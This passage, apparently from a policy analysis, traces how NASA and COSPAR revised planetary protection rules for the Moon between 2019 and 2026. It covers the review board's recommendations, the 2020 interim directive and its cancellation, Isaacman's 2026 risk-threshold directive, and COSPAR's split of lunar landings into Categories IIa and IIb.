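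The board's definitions also fitted the Moon badly. Its glossary described forward contamination as the delivery of "terrestrial biology" to other worlds, and the board advised NASA to tell the public that planetary protection focused on biological contamination. But the Moon was in Category II because of organic chemicals, which the COSPAR policy in the board's appendix also covers. The board did apply the proper test, relevance to chemical evolution, in its lunar recommendation, but a reader who relied on the glossary would have had trouble seeing why a sterile Moon needed any rules.

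### Recommendations that reached beyond the Moon

Some of the board's other proposals influenced the debate over planetary protection more than its lunar proposal did. The board wanted the policy to recognise that encouraging private space missions was "both a NASA and a national objective". US law already required NASA to encourage the fullest commercial use of space, and the 2010 National Space Policy directed agencies to minimise the regulatory burden on commercial activity. The board's new idea was to make commercial growth a consideration within the contamination rules. COSPAR's categories rest on scientific grounds alone. If the policy also has a commercial aim, an agency can have a reason to relax a rule even when the science has not changed.

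The board also recommended that the government supervise private missions in a "transparent, timely, and predictable manner" and keep costs and burdens low where possible. It asked NASA to find ways to simplify compliance for very cheap spacecraft, because paperwork could take up a larger share of their budgets. It wanted NASA to set goals for contamination control and let engineers choose how to meet them, an approach the National Academies had favoured in 2018.

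The board found that following COSPAR's guidelines was one way for a country to show compliance with Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty, and that other mechanisms existed and "may be more appropriate". This description of the law was mostly uncontroversial, since COSPAR's policy had always been voluntary. But it gave the United States an argument for departing from the guidelines without conceding that it had broken the treaty.

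The board also advised NASA to reassess its guidelines at least twice a decade, through a similar body with representatives of "all major stakeholder communities". It expected its own advice to hold for three to five years. Regular reviews could tighten or loosen rules, and they would have let NASA respond faster to the discovery of polar ice. They would also let the organisations that pay to comply with a rule argue against it every few years, while the scientists who benefit from an organic inventory may not need it for decades.

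Some of the board's proposals would not have lightened the rules. It called contamination control "essential" for both government and private missions to places where life might exist. It wanted the government to choose an agency to regulate private missions in which NASA had no significant part. It also noted that NASA could probably influence such missions by making compliance a condition of future NASA business, but warned that overusing this power could discourage companies from working with NASA. Stern's briefing slides, *NASA Planetary Protection Independent Review Board (PPIRB) & Report*, nonetheless list "Reducing Burdens on Missions" among the report's main themes.

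### The National Academies' assessment

In August 2019, before the board had finished its work, Zurbuchen asked the National Academies to review it. The formal task of the ten-member committee was only to comment on whether the board's findings were consistent with the 2018 study. The committee also gave its own view on subjects the study had not covered, including the Moon's category. It completed its report in March 2020.

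A National Academies committee found most of the board's findings and recommendations consistent with the 2018 study. Both groups wanted NASA to revisit its rules often, settle requirements early in a project and write new ones for human missions. Both also wanted one set of measures for government and private missions. But the committee complained that many of the board's conclusions came with no supporting information, so it had to work out what the board meant.

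The committee agreed that NASA and lunar scientists should study whether some landings could be Category I, but attached conditions. An expert group could first review data from Apollo and later missions to check that a region had been explored well enough for a base or mine there not to hamper future science. Missions that touched the ice in the shadowed regions would stay in Category II or higher until scientists knew the ice's composition and what it meant for astrobiology. The committee also valued the rest of the Moon more highly than the board had. It noted that the Moon holds a record of some four billion years of impacts near the Earth, which is directly relevant to the conditions in which early life arose.

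The committee doubted the practical reason for the change, because the difference between the two categories appeared "minimal" to anyone experienced in building space hardware. Even a student team building a CubeSat, a satellite assembled from small standard cubes, would have an equipment list and a project plan that nearly satisfied Category II. NASA's planetary protection office had already produced a one-page inventory form for lunar CubeSats.

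The committee did hear that compliance could be expensive in some cases. Pratt described how hard it could be for entrepreneurs and academics to show statistically that a small spacecraft would not hit a body such as Mars by accident. That cost is real, but it has little to do with a lander meant to reach the Moon. Stern told the committee that his board had sensed there might be a minimum cost that even the simplest spacecraft could not avoid. The committee did not have time to verify this, and suggested that the planetary protection office find out whether such a cost existed and how large it was.

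For large human missions, with astronauts and heavy machinery on the surface, the committee considered it "essentially impossible" to provide a list of every organic material over 1 kg. It thought this would justify Category I for landings in regions that scientists had already explored and evaluated. The difficulty is real, but it doesn't justify reporting nothing. An operator that cannot list every item in a base may still be able to record how much propellant its landers burned, which would help track exhaust, the contamination that travels furthest.

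The sharpest disagreement was over COSPAR. When the committee asked which mechanisms other than COSPAR the board had in mind, Stern named the UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space. That body had not been directly involved in planetary protection since the late 1950s, and in 2017 it had identified COSPAR as the appropriate authority for planetary protection guidelines. The National Academies observed that companies can rarely take part in UN intergovernmental meetings, so a move to the UN committee would have worked against the board's wish for more private participation.

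The two groups also disagreed about the treaty. The board reported a lack of consensus about when the treaty was legally relevant to private organisations. The committee answered that Article VI clearly obliges governments to authorise and supervise them, and that the gap was in American law. The committee also rejected the board's suggestion that NASA could reconsider its precautions for Martian samples because meteorites from Mars have been reaching the Earth for billions of years. Meteorites that survive the trip are mostly tough volcanic rocks, while signs of life are more likely to be found in rocks altered by water.

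These disagreements show that the committee did not simply approve the board's work, but it was not a fully independent check either. Three of its ten members, including its chair, Joseph Alexander, had co-written *Review and Assessment of Planetary Protection Policy Development Processes*, the study the committee was using to assess the board's work. Alexander had presented that study to the board on its first day. Committee member Margarita Marinova had briefed the board on SpaceX's plans in July 2019 and had left the company only recently, according to the National Academies. Scott Hubbard, another member who had briefed the board, chaired a safety advisory panel for SpaceX, and Thomas Young was a retired Lockheed Martin executive. Wagner and Wooster, from the review board, sat on the Space Studies Board, the standing body under which the committee worked, but not on the committee itself.

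### The dispute over industry's role

A board that includes company employees may favour weaker rules, which cost companies less, even if every member acts in good faith. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Takes Step Towards Modernizing Planetary Protection Guidelines* described tension between commercial interests and scientists as central to the review. Companies wanted to explore and extract resources on the Moon, Mars and asteroids without what they saw as unnecessary regulation. When the board reported, the Commercial Spaceflight Federation, whose employee Sanford had helped to write the recommendations, urged their early adoption and full implementation in *CSF Applauds NASA's Planetary Protection Independent Review Board Report*.

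The closest published criticism goes beyond these eleven people. *Ethical Exploration and the Role of Planetary Protection in Disrupting Colonial Practices* (2020) objects that NASA relaxed its restrictions to make Mars easier to reach instead of looking for ways to explore within them. It also warns that existing policy structures leave complex ethical decisions to "unaccountable governments and private companies". On that view, replacing the industry members with more NASA scientists would not have solved the problem, because space agencies also want to fly missions.

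The main defence of the board is that it needed companies' knowledge. The National Academies had criticised the lack of private participation in 2018, before the board existed. Even some people who worried about commercial power wanted companies involved. *Absolute Prioritization of Planetary Protection, Safety, and Avoiding Imperialism* (2019) proposed committees on which "commercial engineers and executives" would sit with planetary protection officers and astrobiologists. Industry members were also a minority on the board, and the seven other members put their names to the same report. SpacePolicyOnline judged the exercise useful in bringing the two communities together.

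Some of the board's advice does reflect this kind of practical knowledge. For example, the board explained that launch companies cannot reliably determine what every customer has put in a payload, a problem that had become public that summer because of undeclared tardigrades aboard the Israeli lander Beresheet. But the board could have learned this from witnesses, since it heard from SpaceX, Lockheed Martin, Maxar and smaller firms during its meetings. Needing these companies' evidence does not by itself explain why their employees should also have helped decide what to recommend.

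It is hard to show that membership changed the lunar recommendation. A committee with no current employees of launch companies also supported a study of Category I, and a planetary scientist with no commercial ties could easily have argued that the equator matters less than the poles. The unanimous report does not show who proposed the idea or whether anyone resisted it. The defence based on expertise is still weaker for the Moon than for the payload problem. The board's practical case rested on the burden of Category II, and its industry members were well placed to say what that paperwork cost, but the board published no estimate.

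## How NASA changed its own rules, 2020 to 2026

The review board had asked NASA to study how much of the Moon it could exempt from planetary protection requirements. On 9 July 2020, nine months after the board reported, NASA issued an interim directive, NID 8715.128, that removed those requirements for about 99% of the lunar surface. The National Academies pointed out later that year that NASA had not completed the study first. Fourteen months after issuing the directive, NASA cancelled it and returned to COSPAR's categories, which COSPAR had just revised. In September 2026 a new administrator, Jared Isaacman, ordered another review, covering the rules for every body NASA explores.

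### The lunar directive of July 2020

The directive put lunar missions in Category II-L if they were going to one of two polar zones, an Apollo landing site or another historic site. All other lunar missions were in Category I-L and had no planetary protection requirements. Category II-L missions had to list the biological material, living or dead, in their hardware and payloads, and crewed ones also had to list how much biological waste they would leave on the Moon and where. Pratt (2020) confirmed in *NASA's Office of Planetary Protection*, a September briefing for the National Academies, that NASA's usual count of bacterial spores did not apply to II-L, so neither category limited the number of microbes on a lander.

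NASA adapted its definitions from COSPAR's. COSPAR's Category I was for bodies of no direct interest for understanding chemical evolution. NASA's I-L also included places "where exploration will not be jeopardized by terrestrial contamination". With this addition, NASA only had to argue that contamination would not spoil the study of the lunar plains, rather than that the plains were uninteresting, a claim the National Academies had questioned that spring. NASA also narrowed COSPAR's "contamination" to "biological contamination" in the definition of II-L, which changed what polar missions had to record.

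NASA relaxed the organic inventory rule even inside the zones it had set aside for protection. Robotic landers bound for a polar crater no longer needed an inventory of the organic compounds in their materials or engine exhaust. *Planetary Protection Categorization of Lunar Missions* (Pieters, 2020) summarised the new documentation as "only biological", which excludes organic substances that are not biological, such as adhesives and exhaust methane.

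When Jim Bridenstine, then NASA's administrator, announced the directive, he said that NASA had to make sure it was inventorying "every kind of biological substance and even nonbiological substance", and gave organics as an example (Gohd, 2020, *NASA unveils new rules to protect the moon and Mars*). The directive did not require that. A reader who relied on his remarks would have wrongly thought that NASA was keeping the organic inventory at the poles.

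II-L's inventory requirement is hard to defend scientifically. It covered only biological material, an inventory the National Academies judged unimportant on the Moon later in 2020, and dropped the organic inventory that helps scientists recognise contamination in the ice. The undeclared tardigrades aboard Beresheet may explain NASA's interest in biological payloads.

### Where the polar zones began

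The zones lay south of 79°S and north of 86°N. Pratt attributed both latitudes to mapping by the Lunar Reconnaissance Orbiter, and COSPAR later used the same ones. Seasly and Benardini calculated that the zones cover about 348,000 square kilometres in the south and 46,000 in the north. Together they make up 1.04% of the Moon's surface.

Press reports differed on what these zones contained. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Issues Interim Modernized Planetary Protection Guidelines* reported that Category II would apply only to the permanently shadowed areas at the poles and to the Apollo and other historic sites. Main Engine Cut Off's *NASA Updates Planetary Protection Policies, Downgrades Most of the Moon* (2020) quoted a SpaceNews report that put the entire polar regions, including sunlit ground, in Category II. Pratt's briefing and the National Academies' account both support the SpaceNews version.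 The confusion arose because the directive named permanently shadowed regions as the exception but defined them by latitude.

Using latitudes let the zones include ice outside permanent shadow, which a rule for crater floors alone would have missed. Pratt showed the committee data from a neutron detector on the orbiter that indicated such ice exists. The two zones were about 23 times as large as the 17,000 square kilometres of shadow that the National Academies assumed when they estimated how much exhaust reaches the ice.

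The directive's lines also left out permanently shadowed regions at lower latitudes, as the National Academies noted. A lander bound for one of them would apparently have been in Category I-L. Seasly and Benardini describe COSPAR's 2008 decision as a response to the risk of disturbing ice at latitudes of 70° and above. Lines at 70° would have enclosed about 6% of the Moon's surface instead of 1%.

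Some outlets also misreported what Category II meant. The category required only documents, but ExecutiveGov reported that it imposed decontamination standards. Axios' *NASA changes rules to protect Moon, Mars from contamination* (2020) said that the protected sites had a small probability of supporting life, although scientists valued the craters for their chemistry, not as a home for life. Bridenstine may have encouraged this mistake by speaking, in the same article, of the risk of contaminating the Moon "from a biological perspective".

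NASA put the Apollo sites in II-L primarily to protect biological materials that the astronauts had left there, according to the SpaceNews report. The National Academies called this a departure from the traditional, narrow focus of planetary protection. II-L also gave the sites little protection, because an operator could land next to an Apollo descent stage and only had to list the biological material it brought.

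### Whom the directive bound

The directive covered NASA's own missions, joint missions, commercial missions that NASA sponsored, and other missions that NASA supported, to the extent specified in the relevant contracts or agreements. Unlike the 2017 directive, it applied to crewed missions as well as robotic ones. It did not apply to private missions without NASA involvement.

The relaxation was useful to companies building landers for NASA. The agency had begun to buy space for its instruments on commercial landers through its Commercial Lunar Payload Services programme. Moon Dialogs' *Planetary Protection and Lunar Activities* (2020) reports that a participant at the event where Bridenstine spoke asked whether the new rules would affect those flights. The directive covered the flights because NASA sponsored them, and a company landing away from the poles and the historic sites would not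 have had to write a planetary protection report.

The legal gap remained for companies working without NASA. In a companion directive issued the same day, *Biological Planetary Protection for Human Missions to Mars* (2020), NASA recognised that the Outer Space Treaty sets requirements for non-governmental entities as well as the US government. The National Academies noted that the lunar directive lacked this statement, although companies were much closer to landing on the Moon than on Mars.

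The Mars directive set no new numerical limits. NASA promised to write guidelines for human missions after more research, including work on the International Space Station, and to publish the data. NASA said in a press release, carried by SpaceNews, that earlier policies "would have constructively prohibited" human exploration of Mars. The release contained no such claim about the Moon, where the old rules had not prevented any landing.

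### Why NASA did not wait for COSPAR

NASA issued its directive in July 2020, while COSPAR still classified the whole Moon as Category II and was consulting scientists about whether to change that. NASA's Lunar Exploration Analysis Group had responded to the consultation on 8 May, drawing on the views of about 40 people in the United States.

Bridenstine stressed that the directives were interim, "not set in stone", and would guide NASA while the international process continued. According to SpacePolicyOnline, the new planetary protection committee at the National Academies would consider them first, and COSPAR's panel would then review whatever the Academies forwarded. The site added that this could take a long time and that NASA was "anxious to move forward".

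COSPAR's president, Len Fisk, did not object. He told SpacePolicyOnline that NASA had kept him informed of its plans and that he looked forward to COSPAR reviewing the directives. He expected harder decisions later, such as dividing Mars into regions with different levels of protection. His reaction was consistent with the support he had offered in 2018.

Others at the event were more cautious. Lindy Elkins-Tanton, the planetary scientist who leads NASA's Psyche asteroid mission, said the lunar poles might hold evidence about how life began and policymakers had to consider how relaxing protections could affect future discoveries. Tanja Masson-Zwaan, a space lawyer at Leiden University, thought states had regulated themselves well enough under COSPAR's voluntary guidelines. But she said assigning places to categories required international consultation, and she hoped the United States would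 continue to seek it.

Alan Stern, who had chaired the review board, supported the directive. He argued that regulatory certainty would help commercial missions and that science would benefit too. Mike Gold, by then NASA's acting head of international and interagency relations, also spoke in its favour. His industry committee had asked for a review in 2018. Moon Dialogs' summary of the wider discussion mentions short investment timetables and warns that "the time value of money must not be forgotten".

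NASA had some good reasons to go first. COSPAR's policy was voluntary, so the agency broke no rule, and an interim directive is easier to correct than a permanent one. NASA also invited feedback, although the directive was already in force. In the directive, NASA acknowledged its "incomplete knowledge of transport mechanisms on the lunar surface" and promised to revise the categories if new information required it. Pieters quoted this passage to the National Academies' committee in September.

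But if scientists did not know how contamination travels from a landing site to the poles, that was a reason to record what each lander released, wherever it landed. Pieters drew a more cautious conclusion than NASA from the same passage, that it would be wise to prevent further contamination of the polar deposits until researchers could assess their value.

Acting early also gained NASA very little time, because COSPAR revised its lunar categories in June 2021, eleven months after the directive. No American spacecraft landed on the Moon in that period, so the directive did not reduce the paperwork for any landing, although it did affect projects still in development. The main practical effect of acting first was that NASA already had its two-zone scheme in place when COSPAR took up the question.

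### How NASA returned to COSPAR's categories

On 24 September 2021 NASA issued permanent requirements for robotic missions, NPR 8715.24, and cancelled the lunar directive along with its 2011 and 2017 rules. The directive had been due to lapse on 9 July 2021 unless NASA extended it.

The new requirements dropped Category I for most of the Moon. An appendix places the Moon in Category II, divided into IIa and IIb, along with Venus, comets and most asteroids. The Category I examples are Io and one type of asteroid. Categories I-L and II-L do not appear. The main text cites COSPAR's policy as amended in August 2020, before COSPAR created IIa and IIb. But the reference list cites the June 2021 version, and the appendix uses that version's categories.

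| | Before July 2020 | Lunar directive, July 2020 | NPR 8715.24, September 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landing away from the poles | Full organic inventory | Nothing | Organic gases from the engines |
| Landing in a polar zone | Full organic inventory | Biological material only | Organic gases from the engines and a full organic inventory |
| Landing at an Apollo site | Depended on nothing but the Moon's general category | Biological material only | No special class |
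| Missions covered | Robotic | Robotic and crewed | Robotic |

The 2021 requirements were stricter than the 2020 directive almost everywhere. Polar landers again had to list their organic materials, and other landers had to report what their engines released. The requirements were still looser than the rules before 2020, because landers away from the poles no longer had to list their solid organic materials. This relaxation is consistent with the research on how far exhaust and outgassing travel.

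NASA also corrected its description of contamination. The lunar directive had addressed biological contamination, but NPR 8715.24 defines forward contamination as coming from "terrestrial organisms, organic materials, and volatiles", which covers exhaust. It describes harmful contamination as unwanted material that damages the study of chemical evolution or the origin of life, or that has negative consequences for people or the Earth's biosphere.

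NASA kept some of the changes from the relaxation. The 2021 definition of Category I still includes places where contamination would not jeopardise exploration. NASA also committed to "balancing the needs of scientific discovery, space exploration, commercial activities, and safety". The review board had asked for something similar, and Bridenstine had spoken of such a balance in 2020. NASA returned to COSPAR's scientific categories, but it could now weigh commercial needs when applying them.

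The appendix would also be easy to change again, because NASA labelled its categories provisional and "subject to administrative change". NASA could apparently move a body to another category without rewriting the whole document. When another organisation leads a mission, NPR 8715.24 leaves it to that organisation to show that it complies with the treaty, and lists following COSPAR's policy as an accepted way to do so.

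In a 2024 presentation to space safety specialists on the history of the lunar rules, NASA officials Seasly and Benardini called I-L and II-L "proposed" categories, although NASA had put them into force. They said that international coordination of the policy was "essential", and that changing the policy had created the potential for last-minute changes to missions caught in the transition, especially those with partners. Users had also needed clearer instructions about which gases to report and what counted as organic. An agency that relaxes a rule to help its partners can therefore cause them trouble if it has to reverse the change a year later.

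Seasly and Benardini also proposed an order for future revisions. Scientists would first identify new evidence and reach a consensus through papers and workshops. Policy specialists would then work out what it implied for the rules, and NASA would assess whether the changes were feasible and how they would affect its missions. In 2020 NASA had issued the lunar directive before asking the National Academies to examine the science.

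### Isaacman's directive of September 2026

NPR 8715.24 was due to expire on 24 September 2026. Five days later, *Planetary Protection Directive From NASA Administrator Isaacman* (Cowing, 2026) published a message in which Isaacman told NASA staff to modernise the agency's planetary protection rules. Isaacman did not mention the expiration date, but he evidently did not think the older rules had lapsed, because he wrote that missions actively searching for life would keep "existing requirements" suited to their investigations.

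His main instruction was to replace detailed rules about microbes on spacecraft with calculations of risk. NASA would "immediately initiate a return" to a limit of at most 1 in 10,000 per mission, as a baseline while the review went on. The number refers to the chance of exposing another world to Earth life that could survive and multiply there. In simplified form, the calculation is

P(contamination) = P(release) × P(transport) × P(survival) × P(growth)

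where each probability assumes that the previous step has occurred. A mission could meet the limit by carrying fewer microbes, or by showing that those it carried were unlikely to escape, reach a habitable place or grow.

According to Isaacman, COSPAR had adopted the number in the 1960s "simply based on" the limits of dry-heat sterilisation. If so, it never reflected a judgement about how much risk to science was acceptable, and returning to it does not by itself bring the rules closer to current knowledge. He also wrote that NASA was now at the end of the original 50-year period of biological exploration. However, COSPAR counts that period from launch, so the planners of a Mars mission launched in 2028 would have to consider contamination until 2078.

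The most puzzling sentence in the directive is "Our objective is to further reduce this threshold". Literally, it means a stricter limit, such as 1 in 100,000. But Isaacman complained that earlier officials had adopted progressively more conservative measures, and he wanted NASA to explore faster, so he may have meant loosening the standard for missions, perhaps to 1 in 1,000. He added that the new threshold would depend on science, reliability data and "NASA's goals", though the goals are not evidence about contamination.

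The two readings differ by a factor of 100. Suppose 100 missions each ran exactly the permitted risk, independently. At 1 in 10,000, the chance that at least one contaminated its target would be about 1%. It would be about 0.1% under the stricter reading and almost 10% under the looser one.

COSPAR was already considering the same number for Mars. On 29 September, the day Cowing published Isaacman's message, COSPAR's planetary protection panel endorsed a proposal that followed a year of consultation (Cowing, 2026, *COSPAR Panel On Planetary Protection Endorses Proposed Update*). Mars missions would be able to show by modelling that their risk was no more than 1 in 10,000 during the 50-year period, or follow the existing detailed rules instead. COSPAR's Bureau still had to approve the change.

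NASA was therefore less isolated than the directive's tone suggests. But Isaacman gave COSPAR a smaller role than NASA had in 2021. He told the planetary protection officer to engage with international partners "such as COSPAR as appropriate", without presuming commitments or timelines, while "preserving NASA's aims". In 2020 Bridenstine had described COSPAR's review as an upcoming step. Isaacman's wording would let NASA finish its own revision even if COSPAR disagreed.

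### What the 2026 directive changes for the Moon

Isaacman did not name the Moon, and the limit of 1 in 10,000 changes almost nothing there. The Moon had no bioburden rule for NASA to replace. Earth organisms cannot multiply on the lunar surface or in the shadowed craters, so the last probability in the calculation is effectively zero, and a lander could carry billions of bacteria and still meet the limit. It could also release tonnes of exhaust over the polar ice, because the limit does not cover chemical contamination.

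The review could matter much more. Isaacman asked for an assessment of the requirements for "all solar system bodies that NASA explores", with recommendations by December 2026. Those requirements include the organic inventories and exhaust reports that Moon missions file. If the reviewers judge every requirement by whether it prevents the spread of life, they will see no purpose in these documents, and NASA could repeat its 2020 mistake.

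They could also reach the opposite conclusion. Isaacman asked for quantitative modelling with the best available data, which for lunar exhaust include the records from each lander.

Nick Benardini, NASA's planetary protection officer, is leading the assessment. In March his office had dismissed biological contamination of the Moon as a concern, but not organic contamination. In 2024 he and Seasly had listed evaluating the organic inventory and its archiving as future work for NASA, so a change to the lunar paperwork was possible before Isaacman became involved.

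The outside experts helping NASA have a narrower task. *NASA Establishes Mars Forward Operational Risk and Contamination Evaluation (M-FORCE) Tiger Team* (Cowing, 2026) reports that the agency invited applications for the team a month before the directive appeared. Its members were to re-examine the chances that microbes escape from a spacecraft, survive and grow on Mars, and to test whether cleaning methods from the Viking missions of the 1970s still work well. The work covers Mars orbiters and landers that do not search for life.

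NASA chose eight outside members, five of them from universities. None of the eight worked for a launch company, in contrast to the 2019 board. *M-FORCE Tiger Team Meets To Modernize Planetary Protection* (Cowing, 2026) listed the members and their fields in October. The fields included microbial ecology, atmospheric science and space law, but not lunar ice or rocket exhaust. The members' findings were to go to Isaacman "in the coming weeks", and NASA planned to release them once they were approved. By 5 December 2026, NASA had published neither the findings nor the recommendations for all bodies.

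Few people outside NASA had responded in print by then. Avi Blizovsky (2026), in the Hebrew article *לקראת משימות מאוישות* ("Towards crewed missions"), asked how NASA would validate its risk models, whose value depends on their assumptions and how NASA tests them. He also questioned how heavy the burden of planetary protection was. The European Space Agency had estimated that its planetary protection measures cost up to about 5% of the budget for the Rosalind Franklin Mars rover mission and less than 1% for the Trace Gas Orbiter. Lunar landers do not have to limit or control microbes as those missions do, so the documentation required for Moon missions probably costs a smaller share still, but NASA has not published a comparable figure.

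## How COSPAR revised its lunar categories

COSPAR, which drew up the categories that NASA returned to in September 2021, started reviewing the lunar rules before NASA wrote its own directive. Its planetary protection panel discussed the Moon in December 2019 and agreed on new rules on 18 May 2021. Like NASA, the panel set different rules for polar landings and other landings, but it kept the whole Moon in Category II, so every landing mission still had to report something. COSPAR has revised its policy twice since then, and in 2026 it began asking more of ordinary landers than it had in 2021.

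### How COSPAR changes a rule

COSPAR set out its procedure for revisions in the March 2017 version of its policy, which the National Academies' *COSPAR Planetary Protection Policy* (2020) reprints. A revision starts with a new discovery or a specific request. Scientists from COSPAR's commissions on planetary science and space life sciences seek a consensus with outside organisations, and the Panel on Planetary Protection turns the result into a draft. The draft then goes for approval to COSPAR's Council and its Bureau, which runs the organisation between Council meetings.

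COSPAR describes a shorter route in its 2026 policy. Outside groups or a subcommittee of the panel supply the science, the panel decides whether to recommend a change, and the Bureau and Council validate it. For its last three revisions, however, COSPAR has recorded only the Bureau's approval. The Bureau took 16 days over the panel's text in 2021, 19 days in 2024 and 32 days in 2025, so most of the argument presumably happens before a text reaches it.

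The panel took its present form in 2018. In slides for an October 2021 meeting, COSPAR (2021) listed nine space-agency appointees and ten scientists and other experts as members. Athena Coustenis, a planetary scientist at the Paris Observatory, chaired the panel. Her vice-chairs were Gerhard Kminek of the European Space Agency (ESA) and Niklas Hedman, a space lawyer at the UN Office for Outer Space Affairs. James Green held NASA's seat.

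Companies had no seats on COSPAR's panel, whereas four of the eleven members of NASA's 2019 review board had come from industry. Companies could speak at the panel's open sessions before the members deliberated in private. The panel still had members with an interest in lighter rules, because agencies, like companies, want to fly missions cheaply. But NASA held only one of the nine agency seats, and the panel worked by consensus.

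The panel's leaders wrote in the same slides that the policy had to rest on current, peer-reviewed science and "should enable the exploration of the solar system, not prohibit it". COSPAR has since loosened the peer review requirement slightly. In 2024 it described the panel's main job as reviewing peer-reviewed knowledge, and in 2026 it changed this to "peer-reviewed/expert" knowledge. The panel can now act on expert advice before it appears in a journal, whether that advice favours a stricter or looser rule.

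### The lunar review, 2019 to 2021

The lunar rules were first on the agenda when the panel met in Vienna on 3 December 2019. According to minutes published by COSPAR (2020), Lisa Pratt, then NASA's planetary protection officer, said the agency had difficulty applying Category II to payloads from other countries. Artemis I, the uncrewed first flight of NASA's Moon programme, was due to carry 13 CubeSats. Pratt offered to share NASA's one-page inventory form with other agencies. Her complaint was about collecting information from many small teams, which a better form could address without a change of category.

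Kminek had asked ESA's planetary protection working group about changing the rules. Several European scientists had replied that they were not very worried that organic contamination would spoil their research, although this was not a full survey. ESA asked COSPAR in writing to consult its two scientific commissions before anyone proposed a change. The panel felt some urgency, because companies planned to land near the poles within a few years and needed to know what COSPAR expected of them.

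Alan Stern presented the review board's report the next day, including its proposal to study how much of the Moon could change category. Steve Squyres of Blue Origin and Paul Wooster of SpaceX, who had served on Stern's board, described their companies' plans. Well before NASA issued its directive in July 2020, the panel therefore knew what NASA's advisers and two of the main companies wanted.

COSPAR went ahead with a consultation in 2020. Coustenis, Kminek and Hedman (2020), in *The COSPAR Panel on Planetary Protection*, presented the results to the National Academies in September, two months after NASA had acted. Of the 90 people who had replied directly to COSPAR:

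- 78 thought the ice and other volatiles in the shadowed regions were of significant interest for studying chemical evolution
- 73 feared that contamination from spacecraft could compromise that research
- 69 were concerned about organic gases from some propellants
- 66 thought a list of organic materials would ease their concerns
- 73 thought protected areas with controlled access would do so

NASA's Lunar Exploration Analysis Group separately sent the questions to more than 700 people and received 31 answers, so people who already cared about the subject may be over-represented. One respondent thought the quantities of contaminants were too small to be a realistic concern, while another wanted an international agreement to confine polar research to one pole until scientists had characterised its volatiles.

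None of the seven questions was about whether landers away from the poles should have lighter rules, the main change COSPAR later made. The consultation provides good evidence that many specialists wanted to protect the polar ice, but much less evidence about whether they would have accepted a shorter inventory for a lander on the lunar plains.

Coustenis and colleagues provisionally concluded that the replies supported keeping the Moon in Category II. They saw a possible case for cutting the inventory to the gases that propulsion and life support release, but did not suggest different inventories for different regions. They also asked where operators should put dead spacecraft and used propulsion stages. The options were to continue without a rule, or to require operators to keep them from hitting the shadowed regions, or from hitting the Moon at all. COSPAR did not add such a requirement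 for the Moon.

Before its May 2021 meeting, the panel also received advice from ESA's working group and from the National Academies' 2020 report, which found that biological contamination posed no threat to the relevant lunar science. The panel reached consensus on 18 May. The Bureau approved the new policy on 3 June, and COSPAR published it in August.

### What COSPAR accepted and what it refused

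COSPAR divided lunar landings into two classes. Category IIb covers landings in permanently shadowed regions or near the poles (south of 79°S or north of 86°N). Category IIa covers all other landings.

The policy that COSPAR (2021) adopted required IIb missions to provide a full organic inventory, but IIa missions had to list only organic products that their propulsion systems might release. Both still had to file the usual Category II plan and reports. In a press release, COSPAR called the change a "net relaxation" for almost all of the Moon's surface. The panel's October slides also labelled the IIa rules "relaxed requirements".

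Category I would have removed the remaining duties for ordinary landings. At the July 2020 event where NASA announced its directive, Moon Dialogs recorded praise for making Category I the default as an example of the flexibility that lunar policy needed. COSPAR did not assign Category I to any part of the Moon. It explained in the press release that volatile compounds could migrate through the Moon's thin atmosphere and become trapped in the shadowed regions. NASA had exempted most landers despite this possibility.

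COSPAR also in effect rejected NASA's approach at the poles. It asked for a full organic inventory, where NASA had asked only for an inventory of biological material, and this was much closer to the scientific concern about the ice. COSPAR created no special class for the Apollo sites.

The 2021 rules still had a weakness away from the poles. They left life-support gases out of the inventory, though the panel's leaders had wanted to keep them in when they briefed the National Academies. A crewed lander on the lunar plains would have had to report its exhaust but not the organic gases vented from its cabin.

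COSPAR left the idea of protected areas for later. More respondents had thought protected areas would ease their concerns than thought a materials list would, but the panel's leaders treated the two measures as equivalent. In July 2021 COSPAR said there was a strong need for scientists to discuss research reserves like those in Antarctica. Countries would probably find a reserve much harder to agree on than a materials list, because a reserve would restrict where missions can go.

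### How the wording changed from 2017 to 2026

The table compares what each version of COSPAR's policy asked of lunar missions, in addition to the usual plan and reports.

| Mission | March 2017 | June 2021 | March 2024 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orbiters and flybys | Organic inventory | No inventory | No inventory | No inventory |
| Ordinary landings (IIa since 2021) | Full organic inventory | Organic products that the propulsion system may release | Same as 2021 | Volatile organic material, leftover propellant and combustion products from propulsion, attitude control and other systems |
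| Polar or shadowed landings (IIb since 2021) | Full organic inventory, listing materials above 1 kg | Same as 2017 | Full organic inventory, with a note that the class includes shadowed regions at any latitude | Complete inventory above 1 kg, including secondary payloads and plausible failures |

#### Orbiters

Coustenis and colleagues still listed an inventory requirement for orbiters in September 2020, but the policy that the Bureau approved on 3 June 2021 dropped it. It is less clear when the panel agreed to this change. COSPAR's 2021 policy attributes the exemption to the panel's meeting of 18 May, but Seasly and Benardini include a slide of that day's recommendation in which orbiters keep the inventory. They may have copied an earlier draft, or COSPAR may have changed the text before the Bureau approved it. The July press release describes only the new rules for landers, so it doesn't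 resolve the discrepancy.

The exemption makes sense for an orbiter that stays in orbit, but some orbiters end their missions by crashing. To address this, NASA's planetary protection office asks in its own guidance for a spacecraft inventory if an orbiter has more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of coming down in a IIb region within 15 years.

Seasly and Benardini calculated that a spacecraft passing directly over both poles spends 8.33% of its path above the IIb polar zones. If it crashed at a random point along that path, its chance of landing in one of them would be about 83 times NASA's threshold. COSPAR's wording would not require an inventory for the same orbiter.

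#### Ordinary landings

COSPAR relaxed its organic inventory rule for ordinary lunar landings in 2021 and partly tightened it in 2026. Operators still do not have to list all of a lander's solid organic materials, but the inventory now covers volatile organic material from the whole spacecraft and any propellant left in the tanks. This appears to bring back gases from life support. It may also cover gases that plastics and paints give off slowly, although COSPAR does not name them.

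The 2026 wording fits the research on contamination better than the 2021 wording did, because organic gas can reach the cold traps whether it comes from an engine or a cabin vent. In its editorial, however, COSPAR described only the new guidelines for icy worlds as substantive, and everything else as editorial changes "to improve consistency, readability, understanding and application". An operator who relied on the editorial could easily miss the extra lunar duty. COSPAR also gave no scientific reason for the duty in the editorial, so it is hard to tell whether the panel was responding to new evidence or trying to state more clearly what it had meant in 2021.

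#### Polar and shadowed landings

COSPAR never dropped its requirement for a full inventory from polar landers. In 2021 it described the Category IIb areas as shadowed regions "and the lunar poles, in particular" two latitude ranges, which could be read as excluding shadowed craters outside those ranges. In 2024 COSPAR added a note that the category covers every permanently shadowed region, whatever its latitude. NASA's 2020 directive had left out the shadowed regions at lower latitudes.

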